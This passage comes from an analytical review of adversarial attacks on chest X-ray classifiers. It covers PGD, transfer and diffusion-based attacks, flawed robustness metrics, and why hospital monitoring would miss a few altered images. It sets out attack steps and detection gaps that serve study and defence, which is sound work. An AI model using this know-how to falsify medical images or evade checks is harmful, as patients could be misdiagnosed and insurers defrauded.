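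The experiment has two other limits that more test images would not fix. The network had only 600 training images and classified all of them correctly by the fifth round of training, so it may have memorised details that a product trained on far more X-rays would not rely on. The attack was also weak. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) tested AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, at a smaller budget of 4/255 (about 0.016). The balanced accuracy of ordinarily trained models fell to 0% on all five medical datasets, including one of chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia. The 62% is therefore no guide to how well a classifier would withstand a stronger attack.

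### Precision when the disease is rare

A third of the test X-rays showed non-COVID pneumonia, a higher share than a doctor would usually see. *Developing a diagnosis calculator to estimate the probability of bacterial pneumonia* puts pneumonia at about 6% of adults who come to an outpatient clinic with a cough, and 10–12% of those who come to an emergency department. *Clinical features for diagnosis of pneumonia among adults in primary care setting* reviews 13 studies, in which 5% to 50% of patients had pneumonia on an X-ray, depending on the study.

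If 50 of 1,000 patients (5%) have the disease, and recall and specificity are the same as in the experiment, the network finds 45 of the 50 on clean images and raises false alarms for 76 (8%) of the other 950. Its precision is 37% (45 of the 121 patients it flags). If an attacker alters all 1,000 images, the network finds 35 cases and raises about 352 false alarms. Precision falls to 9%, compared with 5% if patients were chosen at random.

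These percentages are rough. Eight false alarms among 100 clean images are consistent with a true rate of 4% to 15%, so precision on clean images could be anywhere from 24% to 54%. Precision also depends on the mix of other patients. Half of the 100 images showed COVID-19, but all eight false alarms came from the 50 normal X-rays. If the other 950 patients were all healthy, precision would be about 23% on clean images and 7% under attack.

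Low precision at realistic disease rates is a known problem even without attacks. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, compared 11 teams' systems for finding early cancer in endoscopy images of the gullet rather than X-rays. Several systems separated diseased from healthy images well, but most had low precision when there were 100 healthy images for every diseased one. They warn that frequent false alarms can lead doctors to ignore alarms.

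*Negative predictive value*, the share of negative results that are correct, can also look better than it should when a disease is rare. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a sample of 346 emergency-department chest X-rays, four of which showed a pneumothorax. The AI found three, and its negative predictive value was 99.7%. If an attacker had made the AI miss all four, the value would still have been about 98.8%.

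### Weighing missed disease against false alarms

Under attack, Gabriel and Yusuf's network mislabelled 14 of the 50 COVID-19 X-rays, 13 as another kind of pneumonia and one as normal. Both kinds of error lower accuracy equally, although a false "normal" is more dangerous. The network also gave 29 of the 50 healthy patients a disease label. Gabriel and Yusuf consider this the most alarming result, because false alarms could overwhelm a clinic with few staff. A hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would probably worry more about missed disease.

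*Net benefit* makes this judgement explicit. To calculate it, Van Calster and colleagues multiply the false positives by the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of finding one case, then subtract the result from the true positives. In their example, doctors accept up to nine unnecessary major operations to treat one ovarian cancer, so each false positive counts as one-ninth of a true positive.

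For the 1,000 patients above, that weight gives a net benefit of 45 − 76/9, or about 37, on clean images and 35 − 352/9, or about −4, under attack. Treating nobody would give a net benefit of 0, so using the attacked network would do more harm than good. But if doctors accepted 19 false alarms for each case found, the attacked network's net benefit would be about +16. Whether an attacked classifier does more harm than good therefore depends partly on a medical judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable, which measures of accuracy don't include.

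### How the decision threshold changes the result

Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, applied several thresholds to one AI system at a Munich hospital. The results below are for consolidation, a cloudy area that can indicate pneumonia. A radiologist identified consolidation in 47 of the 200 outpatients. Precision and F1 are calculated from the published figures.

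| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.185 (developer's default) | 53% | 87% | 56% | 0.54 | 79% |
| 0.090 | 81% | 68% | 44% | 0.57 | 71% |
| 0.044 | 98% | 29% | 30% | 0.46 | 46% |

Accuracy on these unattacked images varied by 33 points across thresholds, more than it fell in Gabriel and Yusuf's attack. It was highest at the default threshold, where the system missed nearly half of the cases. A fair attack experiment therefore has to set the threshold on clean images and keep it unchanged. An attacker who lowers a consolidation score from 0.30 to 0.10 hides the finding at the default threshold, but the system still reports it at either of the lower thresholds. At those thresholds, the system flags 40% and 70% of all outpatients, compared with 18% at the default.

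Scores from different products are not comparable. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a South African test of 12 commercial products for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays. At a threshold of 0.5, recall ranged from below 50% to 89.1%. A software update can also change what a score means. A new version of Lunit's software raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61, and keeping the old threshold cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. An experiment that counts an attack as successful when a score drops below 0.5 may therefore have little relevance to a product that uses a different scale. Hospitals also cannot always choose their own threshold. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial tools at their default thresholds because adjustable ones were not available for both.

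### Why AUROC can fall below 0.5

The *ROC curve* plots recall against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold, so there is no need to choose one. The area under the curve, called the AUROC, depends only on how the scores rank diseased cases against healthy ones.

Suppose two diseased X-rays score 0.80 and 0.60, and two healthy ones score 0.45 and 0.25. The diseased X-ray scores higher in all four diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 1. An attacker who knows the correct labels lowers each diseased score by 0.20 and raises each healthy score by 0.20. The diseased X-rays now score 0.60 and 0.40, and the healthy ones 0.65 and 0.45. Only one pair is still in the right order, so the AUROC falls to 0.25. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that the ranking contained no information about the disease, but an attack that uses the correct labels can push the AUROC below 0.5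 by reversing the order of pairs.

Finlayson and colleagues found an almost complete reversal for pneumothorax. Their white-box attack reduced the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.000, and the transferred attack reduced it to 0.014. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports a milder case, in which an attack using an image-generating model lowered a DenseNet's AUROC for atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, from 0.793 to 0.389. Inverting the scores would in principle correct a reversed ranking, but in practice a hospital would not know which images had been attacked.

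AUROC can also stay the same under a serious attack. If an attacker halved all four original scores in the example, their order, and so the AUROC, would not change, but with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would miss both diseased patients. An attack that pushes every X-ray's score towards "normal" could have a similar effect, so AUROC should appear alongside recall and specificity at the threshold in use.

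Accuracy can also understate the damage an attack does. The ordinary X-ray patch that Finlayson and colleagues used as a control barely lowered accuracy, but it cut the AUROC to 0.539, little better than chance. The most likely explanation is that most of the images showed no pneumothorax, so the network could remain accurate by mostly predicting "no finding". The computed patch did more damage, cutting the AUROC to 0.000.

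### When only a few images are attacked

All the figures above for performance under attack are for sets in which every image was altered. A person trying to hide one patient's disease or support one false insurance claim would alter very few. If an attacker alters one X-ray in 1,000 and the network does as badly on those as in Gabriel and Yusuf's test, overall accuracy falls by 27.3/1,000, or about 0.03 percentage points. Even if the network got every altered image wrong, accuracy would fall by only 0.09 points.

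A hospital would not notice such a change in its averages. In a sample of 93,326 X-rays, the number in the LungIMPACT trial, chance alone could move a measured accuracy of about 89% by 0.2 points in either direction. A hospital would need roughly 5 million X-rays with known correct answers to distinguish a fall of 0.03 points from chance.

Hospitals rarely have those answers in time. According to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, hospitals cannot measure sensitivity, specificity or precision in real time, but can compare the AI's result with the radiologist's final report. Hospitals can also track how often the AI reports each finding. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes charts that signal when this rate drifts up or down, though one hidden tumour would barely change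 it.

Average scores can stay steady even when a large share of patients changes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. The classifier's average AUROC hardly moved. A method that compared the images and the classifier's outputs with earlier ones detected the change, but with a delay. When the researchers deliberately altered the mix of patients, scores for individual findings were more sensitive than averages. But the detection method also needed a large change, and with 4,000 images it was triggered only by a 40% increase in the proportion of men. An attack on one X-ray in 1,000 would affect four of those images.

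Checking individual X-rays is more direct. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has reported as normal on its own. This would help measure the ordinary error rate, but if radiologists read one in 20, they would have only a 5% chance of seeing any particular altered image.

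## Why do studies of the same attack disagree?

Finlayson and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both found that a white-box PGD attack reduced a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy to 0%. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues ran PGD on X-rays from the same NIH dataset and reported that one network still had a robust accuracy of 13.78%. They concluded that earlier claims of a 100% success rate were "far from true". Their evidence does not support such a strong conclusion, but their experiment shows several reasons why such results can differ.

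### Sixteen papers, one dataset each

Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2021. Every paper tested its attacks on a single chest X-ray dataset, and nine used a single network design. Nine used a yes-or-no task, such as pneumonia or normal. Only five tested an attack more realistic than a white-box one, and only two included a strong defence.

X-rays often show several findings at once, which a yes-or-no task ignores. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that yes-or-no tasks also make networks look more robust than they are, because a network with many labels is easier to attack. Ma and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since FGSM did more damage when there were more classes, although Ghamizi and colleagues describe those results as showing the opposite. But if extra labels make a network easier to attack, Ghamizi and colleagues' networks, which had 18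 labels, should have done worse than Ma and colleagues'. They apparently did better, which suggests that the two groups were not measuring the same thing.

### Scoring a network on its top findings

The main experiment used six networks of the same design, DenseNet-121. Five were each trained on one dataset: NIH, CheXpert, PadChest, MIMIC-CXR or a pneumonia dataset from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The sixth was trained on NIH, CheXpert and PadChest combined.

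Ghamizi and colleagues scored them with a new measure, *k-robust accuracy*. For each attacked image, they count how many of the *k* findings with the highest true labels are also among the *k* findings that the network scores highest. They divide this count by *k* and average the result over all images. Suppose an X-ray shows an effusion, atelectasis and an enlarged heart, and the attacked network gives its three highest scores to effusion, nodule and hernia. Only effusion matches, so the image scores 1/3 for *k* = 3.

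The results below are for 5,120 NIH images, with *ε* = 1/255 and 25 steps. The transfer columns give the range of results for attacks calculated on each of the other five networks.

| Network's training data | Top 1, white-box | Top 1, transfer | Top 3, white-box | Top 3, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78% | 15.66–15.81% | 21.41% | 21.59–21.75% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 1.31–1.38% | 6.28% | 6.09–6.41% |
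| PadChest | 8.25% | 9.00–9.97% | 34.94% | 34.88–35.41% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 8.16% | 8.00–8.47% | 27.94% | 27.00–27.47% |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 7.09–7.28% | 21.16% | 26.06–27.62% |
| Three datasets combined | 4.78% | 2.25–2.53% | 32.12% | 36.12–36.78% |

The NIH-trained network looks more than eight times as robust as the CheXpert-trained one if only the top finding counts. If the top three count, it drops to fourth under white-box attack and the PadChest-trained network comes first. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that mixing datasets makes a network less robust, but the network trained on the mix comes fifth on one measure and second on the other.

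The choice of test images matters just as much. Under white-box attack, the NIH-trained network had a top-1 score of 13.78% on NIH images, 34.38% on CheXpert images and 3.31% on PadChest images.

### The missing score before the attack

None of these figures shows how much damage the attack did, because the paper does not give k-accuracy on unaltered images. For those images, it reports only that every network had an average AUROC above 0.79. AUROC compares different patients' scores for one finding, whereas k-accuracy compares one patient's scores for different findings, so a network with a high AUROC can still have a low k-accuracy.

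The scores were probably low from the start. *DeepChest* (2025) reports that 60,412 of the 112,120 images in the NIH dataset, or 54%, have no finding. All 18 true labels are zero for such an image, but the formula still requires a "true" top finding, so the sorting rule picks one arbitrarily. An image with one finding has a similar problem at *k* = 3, because two of its three "true" findings are arbitrary. Ghamizi and colleagues do not explain how they handled these ties.

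Some networks also had outputs for findings that their training data did not label. Infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, is a common label in the NIH dataset but is not one of CheXpert's 14 categories. This would lower the CheXpert-trained network's score on NIH images even without an attack. Ranking the 18 findings at random would give scores of 5.6% for the top finding and 16.7% for the top three, and the attacked CheXpert-trained network scored well below both.

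The transfer results are also suspicious. Attacks calculated on five different networks left the NIH-trained network with almost the same top-1 score, within about eight images out of 5,120. All five attacks may have worked equally well, or none may have had much effect and the network may have scored about 16% on unaltered images. In the second case, even the white-box attack would have lowered its score by only about two points. The combined network's top-1 score was higher under white-box attack than under transferred attacks, although an attacker who has the target's weights should do more damage. Scores on unaltered images would have shown whether the attacks had much effect.

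### Rare combinations and the RISK measure

Some mistakes are worse than others, and Ghamizi and colleagues tried to capture this with a measure called RISK. They counted how often each pair of findings occurs together in the NIH labels and gave rare pairs a high weight. To calculate RISK, they took the finding that the network ranked first before the attack, multiplied every finding's score after the attack by the weight for its pairing with that original top finding, and added up the results.

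For example, suppose a network ranks infiltration first before an attack. According to Ghamizi and colleagues, infiltration often occurs with atelectasis but rarely with pneumothorax, so this example gives atelectasis a weight of 0.1 and pneumothorax a weight of 0.9. If the attacked network scores atelectasis at 0.8 and pneumothorax at 0.2, RISK is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. If the scores are swapped, RISK is 0.74.

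RISK has a serious flaw, because it equals zero, the best possible value, when an attack hides all disease by lowering every score to zero. The rarity of a confusion is also a poor guide to its danger, since even a common one can lead to a patient being sent home with an untreated collapsed lung. RISK did not correlate with the other error measures, but that shows only that it measures something different.

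Ghamizi and colleagues made PGD a stronger attack by aiming it at the improbable findings instead of at any error. The NIH-trained network's top-1 score fell to 2.69%. The combined network's top-3 score fell from 32.12% to 11.12% or lower, depending on the loss used, and the RSNA-trained network scored 0% on both top-1 and top-3.

### Does 13.78% contradict the earlier results?

Robust accuracy depends on which attack the researchers tried, and a better attack can only lower it. The 13.78% is therefore an upper limit on the NIH-trained network's robust accuracy. If Ghamizi and colleagues' second attack used the same budget, which the paper does not restate, it lowered that limit to 2.69%, much closer to Ma and colleagues' 0%.

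The studies also set different tasks. Ma and colleagues used the same dataset, attack type and nominal budget, but their images each belonged to exactly one of two, three or four classes. Their networks classified 94.0%, 90.0% and 84.3% of images correctly before the attack and none afterwards. Ghamizi and colleagues asked which of 18 findings came first, on images that might show several or none. A network could fail completely at the first task and still get some credit on the second, partly through arbitrary ties. The 13.78% is a reason not to apply "100% success" to every kind of chest X-ray classifier, but it does not refute the earlier results.

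### Why a larger budget seemed to help the network

Ghamizi and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget, *ε*. As *ε* grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255, the top-3 score fell from 34.56% to 13%, as expected, but the top-1 score rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. They suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space of possible changes.

A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a perfect search would increase the loss at least as much under the larger budget. Ghamizi and colleagues do not report the size of each step. If the steps were very small, 25 of them might not reach the edge of a 4/255 budget. At 0.5/255, scores were about the same with 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps, but the paper reports no such check at larger budgets.

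But too few steps would not easily explain why the top-3 score fell so far over the same range. The attack evidently did more damage as the budget grew. A more likely cause is that PGD increases the network's loss, which does not always lower its top-1 score. On an image with no findings, the attack raises the scores of diseases that are absent. If this pushes the arbitrarily chosen "true" finding to the top, k-accuracy counts the prediction as correct. An attack that scrambled the ranking would also raise a very low score towards the 5.6% expected by chance.

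The paper's figures are consistent with this. It does not name the network used in the budget test, but it may have been the combined network, whose scores at 1/255 fall between the test's values at 0.5/255 and 4/255. That network's top-1 score was about 2.4% under transferred attacks. If those attacks had little effect, its clean score was also near 2.4%, so a stronger attack could raise the score but hardly lower it.

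### Success rates without a starting point

The same gap affects a much larger recent comparison. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested seven networks with seven attacks on CheXpert and three sets of other medical images (tissue slides, skin lesions and retinas). Four of the networks were convolutional and three were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate how each patch relates to the others. The study used five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and also tested attacks made on one network against others in the same family, for a total of 3,500 combinations.

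| Attack success rate on CheXpert | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Vision transformers | 100% | 100% |

The success rate hardly changed with the budget on any of the four datasets. For transferred attacks on convolutional networks, it stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%, even though the largest budget was 16 times the smallest. Curl and colleagues found almost no correlation between success and either the size of the change or how similar the altered image was to the original. They conclude that success rate alone is an inadequate measure. They also conclude that an attacker with one vision transformer could fool others more than 91% of the time.

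Curl and colleagues attacked networks that had been trained on everyday photographs and never on medical images. Such a network either still sorts images into categories of everyday objects or has a new final layer with untrained weights. In both cases, it will give many wrong answers before anyone attacks it. Curl and colleagues counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success and did not report accuracy on unaltered images.

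*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) avoids this problem by counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a network gets 20 of 100 images right before an attack and 5 afterwards. The success rate is 95% by Curl and colleagues' definition, but 75% (15 out of 20) by the stricter one. With no attack, the two rates would be 80% and 0%.

If the networks were wrong on most images from the start, the success rate would be high at every budget and would not correlate with anything. The experiment therefore cannot show that success is independent of the size of the change, and the 100% for vision transformers on CheXpert does not show that they are easy to attack. The attacks had some effect, since convolutional networks made many more errors on CheXpert under white-box attacks than under transferred ones. But CheXpert images can have several labels,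 and the paper does not explain what counted as a correct answer.

As Curl and colleagues point out, success rate doesn't measure how visible an attack's changes to the image are. Two attacks can succeed equally often even if one makes invisible changes and the other makes obvious ones.

### Which network design holds up best?

Gabriel and Yusuf cite earlier comparisons in which ConvNeXt was more robust than other designs. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *CoRPA*, show how a design can seem more robust without performing any better under attack. They trained seven networks on MIMIC-CXR images and attacked them. The mean AUROC of the larger ConvNeXt network fell the least, by 0.121 from 0.653, and that of DenseNet161 fell the most, by 0.319 from 0.843. Both finished at about 0.53, close to chance, so ConvNeXt's drop was smaller only because it started lower.

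Rafferty and colleagues changed the findings in a patient's written report and used an image-generating model to produce a new X-ray from the edited text. When the new report described the same disease by different signs, 47.3% of the networks' answers were wrong. When it added a second disease, 88.2% were wrong, but an answer then counted as correct only if the network ranked both diseases in its top two. Adding a disease also changes the correct answer, so those images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. They did not test images generated from the original reports, so some of the errors may come from flaws in the generated images.

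In one study, DenseNet161 and ResNeXt101 were among the three most robust of seven networks against FGSM and PGD but among the three weakest against the study's own attack. The change in ranking overstates the difference, because that attack's overall success rate was between 76.1% and 82.2% for all seven networks.

The most robust design differs from one comparison to another. *The Robustness of Deep Learning Models to Adversarial Attacks* reports that MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, resisted FGSM and AutoAttack better than other convolutional networks, and suggests that this is because its parameters are sparser. Ghamizi and colleagues compared a DenseNet-121 with a ResNet-50 trained on the same combined data. DenseNet had the higher top-1 score on attacked NIH and CheXpert images, while ResNet scored higher on attacked PadChest images. There is not yet a sound basis for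 choosing a design for its robustness.

### What makes an attack transfer?

The evidence on transfer is better, mainly because Bortsova and colleagues changed one condition at a time in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They attacked networks that detect the 14 findings in the NIH dataset and averaged the results over two attacks (FGSM and PGD) and two network designs (Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121). All the networks in this table started from random weights.

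| Substitute used to calculate the attack | Target's mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.75 |
| Same design, same training images | 0.48 |
| Same design, different training images | 0.56 |
| Same design, half as many different images | 0.59 |
| Different design, same training images | 0.64 |
| Different design, different training images | 0.65 |
| Different design, half as many different images | 0.69 |

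An attacker who knew neither the target's design nor its training images did far less damage than one who knew both. Attacks did more damage when training had started from a public network trained on photographs. When both the target and the attacker's substitute had started that way, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.31 if they shared a design and to 0.50 if they did not. As a control, Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the positions of each attack's pixel changes at random, which left the AUROC at 0.75.

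These results help explain why Finlayson and colleagues' attack, which was transferred between two networks of the same design, did more damage than Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' attack, which was transferred between different designs. They also make Ghamizi and colleagues' transfer scores more puzzling. The networks in that study were trained on different data, so attacks calculated on the target itself should have done clearly more damage than transferred ones.

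Curl and colleagues found that combining gradients from several networks raised the success of transferred attacks from about 81% to 92.3%. But they combined all the networks in a family, apparently including the target, so this was hardly a black-box attack. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent link between how robust a substitute network is and how well its attacks transfer. Its tests used 68 defended networks that classified small photographs, not X-rays.

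### What a study has to state

Before anyone can compare one study's robust accuracy with another's, both studies need to state:

- the task, including how many findings an image can have and how the score treats images with none;
- the score on the same images before the attack, using the same measure;
- whether the success rate includes images that the network already got wrong;
- the type of attack, with the number and size of its steps;
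- the budget and the brightness scale it applies to;
- what the attacker knows about the target's design, starting weights and training data.

The size of a perturbation budget *ε* depends on the brightness scale, which is easy to overlook. Bortsova and colleagues used *ε* = 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about 2.6 grey levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same *ε* would be 5.1 grey levels. Ma and colleagues and Curl and colleagues also rescaled their images to a range of −1 to 1, but they do not specify whether their budgets apply before or after rescaling.

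Comparing defences at a single perturbation budget can also mislead. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which tested defences for ordinary photographs, reports pairs in which one defence is more accurate at the standard budget and the other is more accurate at larger budgets. Plotting accuracy against budget would show this change in ranking.

Some checks can expose a faulty attack within a single study. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a general checklist for such experiments, recommends confirming that success rises with the budget and eventually reaches 100%. White-box attacks should succeed more often than transferred ones, and doubling the number of steps should make no difference. Ghamizi and colleagues' top-1 results fail the first two of these checks. Curl and colleagues should have tested the networks on unaltered images after seeing their nearly flat curves.

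Few studies of medical images report enough detail for a close comparison, and Bortsova and colleagues knew of none before theirs that had set out an explicit threat model. The two most comparable studies are by Finlayson and colleagues and Ma and colleagues. Both attacked the same network design on the same task with the same number of PGD steps, and both reported 0% despite using different perturbation budgets. Ma and colleagues had copied Finlayson and colleagues' method of selecting images, so the agreement is good evidence about one narrow task but weaker evidence about the products hospitals use.

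## Can a manipulated X-ray look ordinary to a radiologist?

In most hospitals, a radiologist still looks at the X-rays that an AI tool processes, so an attack that leaves visible traces may be caught. Keeping pixel changes small does not guarantee that an attack is invisible, because small changes to every pixel can add up to a visible grain across the lungs. A larger change that follows the edge of a rib, however, may look like normal anatomy. Some researchers have therefore stopped limiting pixel changes and instead use image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions.

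An image generator can alter a real patient's X-ray or fabricate a new one. An altered X-ray keeps the patient's ribs, spine and heart outline, so it still resembles that patient's earlier X-rays. A fabricated X-ray usually won't resemble a patient's earlier ones, but a forger can make it without access to any patient's images.

### Turning an image generator into an attack

A *diffusion model* makes pictures by removing noise. Its developers add random noise to training images, and the model learns to predict that noise so that a program can subtract it. Stable Diffusion, a widely used public model, works on a compressed version of the picture, and a written prompt guides its predictions.

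*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, by Basudha Pal and colleagues, uses this process for a white-box attack on chest X-ray classifiers:

1. An encoder compresses the X-ray into a smaller array of numbers, *z*.
2. The program adds random noise, *n*, which gives √*α* · *z* + √(1 − *α*) · *n*. A lower *α* means more noise.
3. Stable Diffusion predicts the noise, guided by a short prompt about a chest X-ray. The prompt contains a placeholder word whose meaning the attack can adjust.
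4. The program subtracts the predicted noise, *p*, and a decoder turns the result back into a full-sized picture.
5. The classifier scores the picture. The program then calculates how to adjust the prompt's numerical form so that the score moves towards the wrong answer.
6. After repeated adjustments, the program keeps the successful picture whose pixels differ least from the original.

The image generator and the classifier stay fixed throughout. Only the part that converts the prompt into numbers changes.

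Subtracting the predicted noise leaves the compressed X-ray with an error of

√((1 − *α*)/*α*) · (*n* − *p*).

A perfect prediction would return the original image. The attack searches for a prompt that makes the prediction wrong in a harmful direction. The formula multiplies each error by an amount that depends on *α*, which sets the noise level: one-third when *α* is 0.9, and 3 when it is 0.1. The noise level therefore limits the attack much as a perturbation budget would, but Pal and colleagues do not report the level they used.

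Pal and colleagues argue that the pictures stay realistic because the generator has learned what images look like. However, the generator, Stable Diffusion, learned mainly from pictures on the web. In *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022), Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues used the original model to generate chest X-rays with and without a pleural effusion, and a classifier could not tell the two groups apart (AUROC 0.514). Further training on X-rays helped a great deal, but Pal and colleagues do not mention any. Their attack starts from a real X-ray, which keeps the result closer to real anatomy, but the generator alone does not guarantee a believable picture.

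### What the attack did to the classifiers

Pal and colleagues tested three network designs on two tasks: detecting atelectasis alone and checking for 15 diseases. In the 15-disease task, the attack succeeded if the network missed every disease on the original label. The table gives the AUROC.

| Task | Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
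| Atelectasis | DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis | ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis | EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| 15 diseases | DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| 15 diseases | ResNet | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
| 15 diseases | EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

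The diffusion attack reduced performance the most in every row, by the widest margin for atelectasis on ResNet and EfficientNet. On the 15-disease task, the older attacks alone brought all three networks close to chance. In the examples that Pal and colleagues show, an X-ray with an effusion was misclassified as emphysema, a lung disease that destroys the air sacs, and three X-rays with no disease were each classified as having one.

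The ResNet result for atelectasis casts doubt on the comparison. PGD lowered the AUROC by only 0.011, whereas Finlayson and colleagues' white-box PGD attack lowered another ResNet's AUROC from 0.937 to 0.000. Too small a perturbation budget is unlikely to explain the difference, because Pal and colleagues describe visible patterns in their PGD images. Their attack probably had a fault, such as too few steps or steps of the wrong size. Alternatively, they may have calculated it on a different network.

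FGSM also did more damage than PGD in three of the six rows, although PGD should normally do more at equal budgets. FGSM's images were much more distorted, so it may have had a larger budget, but the paper reports neither budgets nor step counts. The diffusion attack clearly beat these versions of the older attacks, but it is doubtful that it would beat a PGD attack as effective as Finlayson and colleagues'.

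### How similar were the images?

Pal and colleagues used three standard measures of image similarity. The first, *SSIM* (structural similarity index measure), compares two images through small windows. In its usual form, the score for each window is

(2μ₁μ₂ + a)(2σ₁₂ + b) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + a)(σ₁² + σ₂² + b)).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the window in each image, σ₁² and σ₂² measure the contrast, and σ₁₂ measures how closely the two patterns match. The small constants a and b prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

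*LPIPS* (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes the original and altered images through a neural network and compares the extracted features. A score of 0 means no difference. *FID* (Fréchet inception distance) compares the overall spread of features in the altered set of images with that in the original set, so it does not measure how closely each X-ray resembles its own original. On both metrics, a lower score means greater similarity.

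| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.516 | 0.805 | 145.6 |
| PGD | 0.812 | 0.608 | 86.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.849 | 0.240 | 62.6 |
| Diffusion attack | 0.908 | 0.167 | 51.2 |

The diffusion attack again scored best, but the scores for FGSM and PGD depend heavily on the budgets the experimenters chose. Ma and colleagues reduced a ResNet's accuracy to 0% with a budget of one grey level, at which a PGD image would be almost identical to the original. A fair comparison would match the attacks for similarity and compare the damage, or match them for damage and compare the similarity.

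None of the three measures shows whether an altered X-ray still supports the same diagnosis. Suppose an attacker erases a nodule 10 pixels wide from a 224-by-224 X-ray. With windows 11 pixels wide, only about 400 of roughly 50,000 windows overlap the nodule. Even if SSIM fell to 0 in all of them, the average would still be about 0.99, although the nodule is gone. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise use SSIM and LPIPS to measure resemblance, not diagnostic correctness.

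### Could rebuilding the X-ray explain the errors?

The attack compresses each X-ray, adds noise, removes the noise and decompresses the result. Any of these steps could erase details that a classifier relies on, even with an ordinary prompt. The obvious control is to rebuild the same X-rays without attacking them and measure the AUROC again, but Pal and colleagues do not report doing this. The likely answer therefore has to be inferred from other experiments.

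Compression alone seems to do little harm. Chambon and colleagues passed 1,000 MIMIC-CXR images through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder without adding noise. The average SSIM was 0.93, and a DenseNet's AUROC for atelectasis was almost unchanged (0.805 before, 0.807 after). AUROC fell by 0.02 or more for only two of 12 findings, lung lesions and pneumothorax. The drop for lung lesions, from 0.766 to 0.728, suggests that compression affects small abnormalities most.

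Scores can shift even when the AUROC stays stable. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) describes a different encoder and decoder, built for chest X-rays. Rebuilding X-rays with them lowered a classifier's scores by an average of 0.12 for X-rays with the disease and 0.04 for those without it. An X-ray with the disease that scored 0.58 might therefore drop to 0.46. In the atelectasis task, Pal and colleagues count an attack as successful if the score is on the wrong side of 0.5, so they would count this X-ray as a success even if the prompt had no effect.

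Adding and removing noise can do far more damage. Bertrand and Cardei (2026), in *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, rebuilt small areas cut from mammograms this way, with no attacker. At a medium noise setting, a classifier's AUROC for distinguishing benign from malignant masses fell from 0.802 to 0.461. They describe this as below chance, but their confidence interval, about 0.38 to 0.54, includes chance. At the lightest setting, AUROC for all lesions together was unchanged, even though SSIM was only 0.866.

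Pal and colleagues' images had a higher SSIM, 0.908, which suggests that rebuilding alone did little harm. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different generators, and because a whole chest X-ray has large smooth areas that raise the average SSIM. The learned prompt probably caused most of DenseNet's fall from 0.793 to 0.389. Rebuilding could account for a larger share of ResNet's smaller fall, from 0.756 to 0.565.

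### What the clinician saw

Pal and colleagues also had a clinician assess the altered X-rays. The clinician's diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of images from the atelectasis task and 73.8% from the 15-disease task. The 73.8% figure appears only in the abstract.

The paper refers to the clinician in the singular and recommends that later studies use several radiologists. It does not give the number of images, but a rate of 95.9% requires at least 49 images and a rate of 73.8% at least 42. If those were the actual numbers, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99% for the first and from 59% to 85% for the second. Radiologists also sometimes change their minds about an unaltered X-ray, so without a repeat reading of the originals, nobody can tell how many of the changed diagnoses were due to the attack.

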